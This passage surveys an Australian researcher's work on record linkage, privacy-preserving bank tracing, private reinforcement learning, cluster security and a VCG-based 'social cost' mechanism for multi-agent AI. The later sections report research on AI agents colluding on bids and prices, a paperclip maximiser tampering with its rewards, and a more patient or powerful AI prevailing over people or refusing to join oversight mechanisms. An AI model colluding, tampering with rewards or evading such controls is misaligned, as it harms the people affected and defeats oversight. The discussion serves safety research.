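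With a threshold of 0.8, PSig links record 1 to record 2 and record 2 to record 3. It then gives all connected records the same identifier, so records 1 and 3 are grouped together even though they have different addresses and no phone number in common. This step can also spread mistakes, since one false link between two women named Maria Lopez who shared a phone would merge their records. Users can add checks for such cases, such as one that separates a person from a company with the same name.

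Zhang and colleagues tested PSig on four small public data sets and on North Carolina voter registrations from 2014 and 2017. In the table, precision is the percentage of PSig's links that were correct, recall is the percentage of true links it found, and the F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. The "best earlier" column shows the highest score among five existing methods.

| Data | Records | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Best earlier F-measure | Time (seconds) |
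|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, DBLP and Google Scholar | 66,879 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 10 |
| Publications, DBLP and ACM | 4,910 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 6 |
| Products, Abt and Buy | 2,173 | 87.9 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 6 |
| Products, Amazon and Google | 4,589 | 60.2 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 10 |
| Voters, 2014 and 2017 | 13,477,617 | 96.3 | 89.5 | 92.8 | none | 307 |

On the small datasets, PSig led by at most 0.8 points, and the authors reported the best of several settings, as earlier evaluations had done. The voter result is more impressive because a third of the voters had changed their home address between the two dates and 48% had changed their phone number.

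The largest run covered 3.99 billion entries in reports to an unnamed Australian Government agency. PSig reduced them to 269 million distinct records and resolved these in about three and a half hours on eight servers. Nobody had a list of correct matches for this data, so the run tested speed but not accuracy. Because a false link would be worse for the agency than a missed one, the authors added a similarity check, which rejected 38% of the proposed links.

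PSig was fast enough for the agency to rerun the full data set daily, even though up to a million new records arrived each day. Adding new records piecemeal can give different results from processing everything at once, and such differences are a problem when the results may become evidence in court.

PSig compares whole words, so it cannot link a record that has a typing error in every word. It also depends on which fragments the user chooses. ANU reports that PSig is used against welfare fraud, but gives no figures on cases found or money recovered.

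### Following money between banks

Entity resolution works when one agency holds all the records. Money launderers often move funds through several banks, and each bank sees only the transfers to and from its own customers. Australian banks must report large cash transactions and all international transfers to AUSTRAC, but by default they do not report domestic transfers between banks. Privacy law limits large-scale matching of customer data, and a bank that learns of a suspicion might accidentally tip off the suspect.

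*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) surveys technologies that could let banks and AUSTRAC analyse financial data without pooling it. One method, FinTracer, traces money across banks using homomorphic encryption, which lets a bank add numbers it cannot read. Only the holder of a secret key can decrypt the total.

Their example involves fraud against the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for Australians with disabilities. AUSTRAC wants to find accounts that received the scheme's money, either directly or through up to three transfers between banks. The scheme pays account a1 at bank A, which pays b1 and b2 at bank B. Account b1 pays c1 and b2 pays c2, both at bank C, and these two accounts both pay d1 at bank D. The protocol works as follows:

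1. Each bank gives its accounts encrypted tags. The tag is 1 if the scheme paid the account directly and 0 otherwise.
2. For each transfer to another bank, the sending bank passes on the payer's encrypted tag.
3. The receiving bank adds this to the tag of the account that received the money.
4. The banks repeat steps 2 and 3 once for each further transfer that AUSTRAC wants to follow.
5. AUSTRAC decrypts the final tags. Any tag above zero marks an account that the money reached.

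The table shows the values inside the encrypted tags.

| | a1 | b1 and b2 | c1 and c2 | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Bank A already knew that the scheme had paid a1. The other banks receive tags only for transfers they had already processed. Encrypting the same number twice gives different results, so these banks cannot tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0 and do not learn which of their customers the money reached. AUSTRAC identifies those accounts without collecting the banks' full transaction records.

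Some information still leaks. The size of a tag depends on how many routes the money took and how few transfers it needed, so it reveals something about the network. AUSTRAC also learns about innocent recipients, such as a shop where a fraudster spent the money. Someone could reconstruct parts of the banks' data from many traces, so the working versions add random noise at several steps. Li and colleagues similarly warn that in private set intersection, where two parties compare lists and learn only the shared entries, enough repeated comparisons would reveal a whole list.

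After a successful trace, investigators still have to connect the money to an offence such as fraud or drug trafficking.

The Fintel Alliance tested homomorphic encryption in its Alerting Project, which used a simulated network of institutions and a sample of real data covering more than 100 million accounts. Public documents show only part of what Ng did in this area. Ng worked on PSig while affiliated with AUSTRAC and ANU, according to the PSig paper. Ng also received $8.7 million in funding from the Fintel Alliance expansion, but ANU does not say which projects it paid for. In their survey, Li and colleagues credit FinTracer to a separate paper and name no individuals when they describe the Alerting Project, so the survey does not show whether Ng contributed to either.

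### Learning from a population in private

Noise can limit what results reveal about one person, and differential privacy makes this limit exact. It compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M is differentially private if, for every set Ω of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ Ω) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ Ω) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If δ is negligible, one person's record can make an output at most 1.65 times as likely when ε is 0.5, and at most 148 times as likely when ε is 5.

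Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024) applied this to reinforcement learning in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*. Their agent tries to control an epidemic, as Ng's logic-based AIXI agent had done, but in far larger populations. At each step, a trusted data collector samples N people and calculates the shares who are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. The collector adds noise to these shares before passing them to the agent. The agent also calculates its rewards from the noisy shares, so the method works with any learning algorithm.

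Replacing one person in a sample of N people changes at most two of the shares, each by 1/N, so the collector needs to add less noise when the sample is larger. For a privacy budget of ε′ per step, the noise has an average size of 2/(Nε′).

The guarantee covers whether a person's data was in the samples over the whole run, but it does not always hide whether the person was infected. Yang-Zhao and Ng give the example of a contagious flu in a close community where either everyone is ill or nobody is. Even a noisy count reveals which, and therefore the status of a resident named Alice, whether or not the collector sampled her. Hiding her status would usually take so much noise that the data would lose its value.

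Privacy also reduces the incentive to lie. Someone who fears a lockdown might want to conceal an infection, but one report has little effect on the noisy result. If the person's utility runs from 0 to 1, lying can raise their expected utility by at most ε′ at that step.

To measure how much privacy reduced performance, Yang-Zhao and Ng simulated epidemics on three real social networks, with about 82,000, 197,000 and 1.1 million people. The agent could quarantine none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the population, starting with the best-connected people. They compared the private agent with the same algorithm without noise, in runs of 500,000 steps each.

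With a total ε of 5 or more, the private agent performed close to the ordinary one on all three networks, and almost identically on the largest. Its performance fell when ε was below 1, most of all on the smallest network, but on the largest it was still quite close to the ordinary agent's at 0.5. The authors showed these differences as learning curves and gave no single figure for the loss in performance.

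The noise formula explains the pattern. Spreading a total ε of 0.5 over 500,000 steps leaves an ε of about 0.00007 per step. With a sample of a million people, the noise averages about 2.7 percentage points. With the 74,000 people sampled from the smallest network, it averages about 37 points, which hides most of the information the agent needs.

Yang-Zhao and Ng also proved a bound on the error that privacy adds to the agent's estimates of future reward. The bound approaches zero only if both the sample and the privacy budget per step grow. With budgets as small as those in the experiments, one term of the bound barely shrinks, so the evidence that the method works at these settings comes from the simulations. The proof also doesn't show how long an agent would need to learn a good policy.

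### Securing the computers

All these methods depend on the security of the machines that run them. In *Enabling Secure and Ephemeral AI Workloads in Data Mesh Environments*, Patel and Ng (2025) proposed a way for teams in large organisations to create their own computing clusters and delete them after use. A central group maintains the templates and security policies, and each team builds its cluster from them, either in a commercial cloud or on the organisation's own machines.

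The clusters run Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. It repeatedly compares the cluster's actual state with a written description of its intended state, and corrects any difference. Kubernetes is hard to set up safely, and Patel and Ng note that misconfiguration is the most common security problem in cloud computing. Shared templates reduce this risk because teams no longer have to configure every cluster by hand.

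Separate clusters also reduce the damage that one intruder can do. Kubernetes only weakly isolates teams that share a cluster. In August 2024, the security firm Mandiant reported a flaw in Microsoft's Kubernetes service that let an attacker read all the secrets in a cluster, such as passwords. If each team had its own cluster, a similar attack would expose fewer secrets.

The design also uses operating systems that administrators replace instead of modifying. This prevents the gradual, unrecorded changes that can make a long-running system hard to check. Patel and Ng's working prototype, sskuba, shows that such a platform can be built, but measuring how much safer it is would require attacks on real or simulated clusters.

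These controls cover the infrastructure but not the behaviour of the models that run on it. A template can ensure that a fraud-detection model runs on approved software and that only authorised staff can reach its data, but it does not make the model less likely to wrongly flag honest welfare recipients. Similarly, an AI agent with permission to approve payments could approve harmful ones without breaking any security rule. Finding such failures requires testing a system's decisions and monitoring its actions.

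## The turn to AGI safety and a price on social harm

In a December 2024 blog post, *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent Universal Reinforcement Learning*, Ng wrote of being "a late convert" to the importance of AGI safety. Ng had started to take the problem seriously only about a year earlier, and did not explain why. Ng now considered it one of the key problems of our time, and had left the management track in April 2024 to spend more time on its technical side. Ng also counted the earlier work on privacy technology as part of AI safety.

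Ng had set out the problem in a 2023 post, *A Simple Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines two older definitions. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1955 as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Ng wrote that engineers largely know how to make AI safe if it can achieve goals only in a narrow range of environments, but that much research remained for "widely intelligent" AI. Ng planned to work on that research.

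Legg and Hutter made their definition exact by scoring an agent on the same weighted average of rewards that AIXI maximises. However, nobody can compute the score, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so it cannot serve as a test of how general a real system is.

Ng's first paper with this new focus was the one on social cost, written with Samuel Yang-Zhao and Timothy Cadogan-Cowper. It appeared in December 2024 and was revised in April 2025. The paper addresses how to measure the harm that AI agents cause one another and people when many of them act in the same environment, which a 2018 survey of AGI safety had listed as an open problem. As a partial answer, Ng and colleagues propose making each agent pay for the harm it causes.

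### Charging an agent for its presence

The paper starts from the tragedy of the commons. A fishing crew keeps its whole catch but shares the cost of a shrinking fish stock with every other crew, so each has a reason to take too much. One remedy is for a regulator to charge for the harm, which requires knowing how large the harm is. Another is to cap the total harm, issue permits up to the cap and let the participants determine a permit's value.

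Ng and colleagues take the second approach and use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism to run the market. Each agent i reports a value vᵢ(a) for every joint action a, meaning a combination of actions by all the agents. The mechanism selects a*, the joint action with the highest total reported value. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = maxₐ Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*)

The first term is the most the other agents could have had if agent i had not taken part. The second is what they get with agent i taking part. The difference is the social cost of agent i's participation.

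In the paper's main example, two oil refineries bid for 3,000 pollution permits. Refinery 1 bids $8.4 million and Refinery 2 bids $6.1 million, so Refinery 1 wins. Without Refinery 1, Refinery 2 would have had permits worth $6.1 million to it, so Refinery 1 pays that amount and gains $2.3 million. Refinery 2 pays nothing because its presence did not change who won.

Neither refinery could have done better by lying. If Refinery 1 had bid $7 million, it would still have won and paid $6.1 million, and if it had bid $6 million, it would have lost the permits. Refinery 2 could have won by bidding $9 million, but it would then have paid $8.4 million for permits worth $6.1 million to it. In general, an agent's report affects which action the mechanism selects but not the first term of its payment. The agent's value minus its payment equals the total value for everyone minus that term, so the agent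 does best when the mechanism maximises the true total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that researchers already use the same formula to train cooperating agents, rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution to the team.

The $6.1 million measures the harm to the other bidder. It excludes any harm from the pollution, because the people who breathe the air did not bid.

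### Agents that plan ahead

An AI agent makes many decisions, and each affects what it will gain and pay later, so Ng and colleagues repeat the mechanism at every step.

What an agent should report is less obvious than in a single auction. Suppose a factory has material for two units of a product and can make one per day. Agents A, B and C value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and C arrives only on the second day. If the agents report only their expected rewards, A and B know they will each get a unit, so they don't compete on the first day and the winner pays nothing. The other must outbid C on the second day and pays 60. B can then overstate its first-day value slightly, win the first unit and gain 80 instead of 20.

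Ng and colleagues remove this incentive by having agents subtract their expected future payments from their expected rewards. A now values going first at 100 and waiting for B at only 40, since waiting means paying 60 the next day. B's corresponding values are 80 and 20. Whichever agent goes first now also pays 60, so A ends with 40 and B with 20 in either order.

With values defined this way, an agent's best response is to report truthfully if all the other agents do too. This is weaker than the guarantee for a single auction, where honesty is best whatever the others do. The proof also assumes that every agent fully knows the environment and the mechanism, which the paper calls "extreme assumptions".

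The agents must also follow the same convention about what their reports include. In another example from the paper, two agents value a treasure at 100 and 90, and only one can enter the tunnel that leads to it. If both report these values, the first agent enters, pays 90 and gains 10. But if the first agent subtracts the payment it expects and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the mechanism sends the second agent, which values the treasure less.

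Real agents would have to learn their values. Ng and colleagues suggest using a modified DynamicHedgeAIXI, which predicts payments as well as rewards and reports the value of every action instead of choosing one. If each agent gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, the group should approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A group of AIXI agents cannot meet this condition, because AIXI considers only computable environments and another AIXI is not computable. Ng and colleagues say their agent has a "realistic chance" of meeting it, but do not prove that it will.

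Learning errors weaken the incentive to be honest, but not necessarily by much. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proves that when a VCG mechanism uses learned preferences, the learning error limits how much an agent can gain by lying.

Language models raise a different difficulty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that whether they bid truthfully in a sealed-bid VCG auction depended on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the VCG guarantee fails for such agents because their preferences change with the prompt, so they have no single true value to report. This objection is strongest for a model that acts on its own behalf. A company that bids through a model still has a valuation, and the practical question is whether the model reports it.

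### Two refineries under a cap

In the refinery example, each refinery can produce up to 100 million litres of fuel a day at a profit of 20 cents per litre, and Refinery 2 emits twice as much greenhouse gas as Refinery 1 for the same output. If pollution costs nothing, both run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 units a day. At a fixed price of $190 per unit, Refinery 1 cuts its output to 62.7 million litres and Refinery 2 to 50.7 million. Ng and colleagues give the resulting emissions as about 28,682 units, although their formulas yield about 28,040.

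They then replace the fixed price with a cap of 15,000 units a day and sell the permits in five lots of 3,000. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if each refinery always bids the full immediate value of a lot.

| Lot | Refinery 1's bid | Refinery 2's bid | Winner | Payment | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.1 | Refinery 1 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.1 | Refinery 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
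| 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Refinery 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Refinery 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Refinery 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Refinery 1's bid drops after the first lot because the first 3,000 permits let it produce 42 million litres and the next 3,000 would add only 8 million. Together the refineries pay $11.2 million, or about $750 per permit. Refinery 1 wins more permits but makes less profit, $3.1 million against $5.3 million.

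Ng and colleagues next let two reinforcement learning agents choose the bids using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and updates those estimates with experience. The agents saw only how many permits each refinery had won so far. The three experiments differed only in what the agents were rewarded for.

When each agent's reward was its own profit, the average price settled at about $100 per permit and each refinery made about $9 million. The agents were not told to cooperate, yet they paid far less than refineries that bid the full value of each lot. They had not necessarily learned a cooperative strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), which reviews similar experiments with sellers, cites Abada and Lambin's view that such results can come from imperfect exploration, in which agents try the profitable alternatives too rarely to learn their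 value.

When the reward was the refineries' joint profit, the price fell to zero. Both agents bid zero for the first lot, and a random draw decided the winner. The winner then bid zero for the second lot to let the other have it, and they divided the remaining lots in a fixed order. The run shows that learning agents can coordinate without communicating, but not that rivals would choose to, since the experimenters had given these agents a shared goal.

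In the third experiment, each agent was rewarded for its own profit and penalized for the other's. The price oscillated around $550. In one sample of the final policy, Refinery 1 won all five lots. It paid $1.9 million for one that was worth $1.0 million to it, because losing $0.9 million was better than letting its rival gain $4.2 million.

The price was therefore an unreliable measure of harm. It fell to zero although each refinery still valued the permits that the other took, and it rose when the agents bid to hurt each other. The higher price also came with a worse allocation. The joint-profit agents divided the permits 9,000 to 6,000, as in the table, and could have made about $19.5 million in profit before paying for them. In the hostile sample, Refinery 1 had every permit, and that profit was only about $12.4 million. Collusion moved $11.2 million from the seller of the permits to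 the refineries without wasting any permits.

The cap held in all three experiments because the number of permits did not depend on the bids. This is an advantage over any scheme that relies on bidding to limit pollution. However, the simulation assumed that refineries emit no more than their permits allow, so it did not test enforcement. Someone outside the market also had to choose the cap of 15,000. Ng and colleagues used one random seed for all three experiments, so the results do not show how much prices would vary between runs.

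### The paperclip argument

The paper applies the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the system were capable enough, it might turn every available resource into paperclips, including those that people need to live. Ng and colleagues argue that a social cost on its actions could help prevent this:

1. Several powerful agents share the environment, and making more paperclips is incompatible with the actions that others would take to stop it.
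2. Each further batch of paperclips brings the maximiser less reward than the one before.
3. Each further batch threatens the other agents more, so they place a higher value on stopping production.
4. At some point the others' combined value for stopping exceeds the maximiser's value for continuing.
5. A VCG-style mechanism selects the option with the higher total value, and production stops.

Suppose the maximiser values three successive batches at 12, 8 and 5, and the others value preventing them at 2, 5 and 9. The mechanism allows the first two batches, charging the maximiser 2 and then 5, and blocks the third. It permits harm when the maximiser gains more than the others lose. The payments go to the mechanism, so the agents harmed receive no compensation.

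Potential victims may also have to pay when production is stopped. If one agent holds the whole value of 9, the payment formula charges it 5, because its presence deprives the maximiser of a batch worth 5. If nine agents each hold a value of 1, nobody pays, because any eight of them would have blocked the batch without the ninth. Ng and colleagues discuss a similar problem in trade, where the basic mechanism can charge an owner for keeping something that a buyer wants. They offer two solutions, both of which require the mechanism to subsidise the trade.

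### Where the premises could fail

A paperclip maximiser seems unlikely to have diminishing returns. Ng and colleagues say that the environment will provide smaller rewards, which roughly describes a company that earns less from paperclips as the market fills. But a program that receives one point per paperclip gains as much from the billionth as from the first. The argument can still hold if the others' losses keep growing. With a constant value of 12 per batch, and losses of 2, 5, 9 and 14, production stops before the fourth batch instead of the third. But if the program values each batch at a million, it can continue under the mechanism until the others' losses from a single batch exceed a million. The model doesn't limit how much an agent can pay, so the result depends on how one converts a machine's reward into the same units as human welfare.

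The maximiser might also tamper with its rewards. If it could set its reward for the next batch to any number, it could truthfully report an enormous value and win every decision. VCG would not prevent this, because it gives agents a reason to report their goals honestly, whatever those goals are. Ng and colleagues explicitly assume that other controls prevent tampering, and refer to research on how a single agent can learn its goals robustly. They present social cost as a complement to such work and expect that no single control will be enough.

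Ng and colleagues concede that if a single superintelligent system's welfare outweighs everyone else's, production stops only when that system wants it to. This imbalance could arise by design, by accident, or gradually, as early advantages bring further ones. They suggest that additional measures, such as partial lotteries, could slow that gradual process. They also cite a theorem about groups of learning agents that value the future differently. If the group always settles on policies that can't be made better for some members without hurting others, the most patient agent ends up as a "dictator" whose preferences determine the outcome. An AI system might therefore prevail over people because it is more patient, even if it is not stronger.

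Several agents of similar power could still combine against everyone else. The VCG mechanism discourages an agent from lying alone but does not prevent groups from coordinating their reports, as the refineries' zero bids show. The closest recent evidence comes from studies of pricing. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning bidders in simulated power markets kept their gains above the competitive level without being designed to collude, particularly when the network's limits were binding. The paper describes this as an alarm bell, not a conclusive result. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents began to collude on prices after an average of 195.1 rounds.

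This cooperation may be easy to disrupt. When the same researchers paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, sustained collusion did not emerge. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) re-examined Q-learning sellers that seemed to keep prices high by punishing any rival who undercut them. The sellers reacted the same way to a rival who raised prices, and they undercut even an opponent that did punish them for it. An environment with many different kinds of AI agent may therefore be safer than one with many copies of the same system. This inference is tentative because the experiments had few participants and simple choices, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that real pricing systems widely use Q-learning.

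Whether agents can collude also depends on how they learn. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that agents cannot collude if they avoid every action that is worse than some other action no matter what their rivals do. It also shows that agents can collude while minimising regret, the difference between their results and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Ng and colleagues list low regret as one sign of successful learning, so a designer who wanted to prevent collusion would have to require more than low regret.

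Their own answer to collusion is a variant called the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. Agents make payments to each other that sum to zero, and an agent that reports truthfully receives a guaranteed expected utility, whatever the others report. The mechanism is collusion-proof, but whoever runs it must know or learn every agent's values, whereas in the basic version only the agents need to. Learning those values may be as hard as the original safety problem when the systems are more capable than their overseers. The variant also gives all agents the same planning horizon, which the basic version does not require.

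The mechanism requires agents to take part. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can enforce it outside platforms built for the purpose, and that it would not work on AGI agents "in the wild". An online marketplace can exclude a trading program that refuses to pay, but a system that can obtain money and computing power elsewhere has no need to join. For such systems, Ng and colleagues offer the ideal mechanism as a benchmark for weaker mechanisms, such as those that recommend a joint action without enforcing it.
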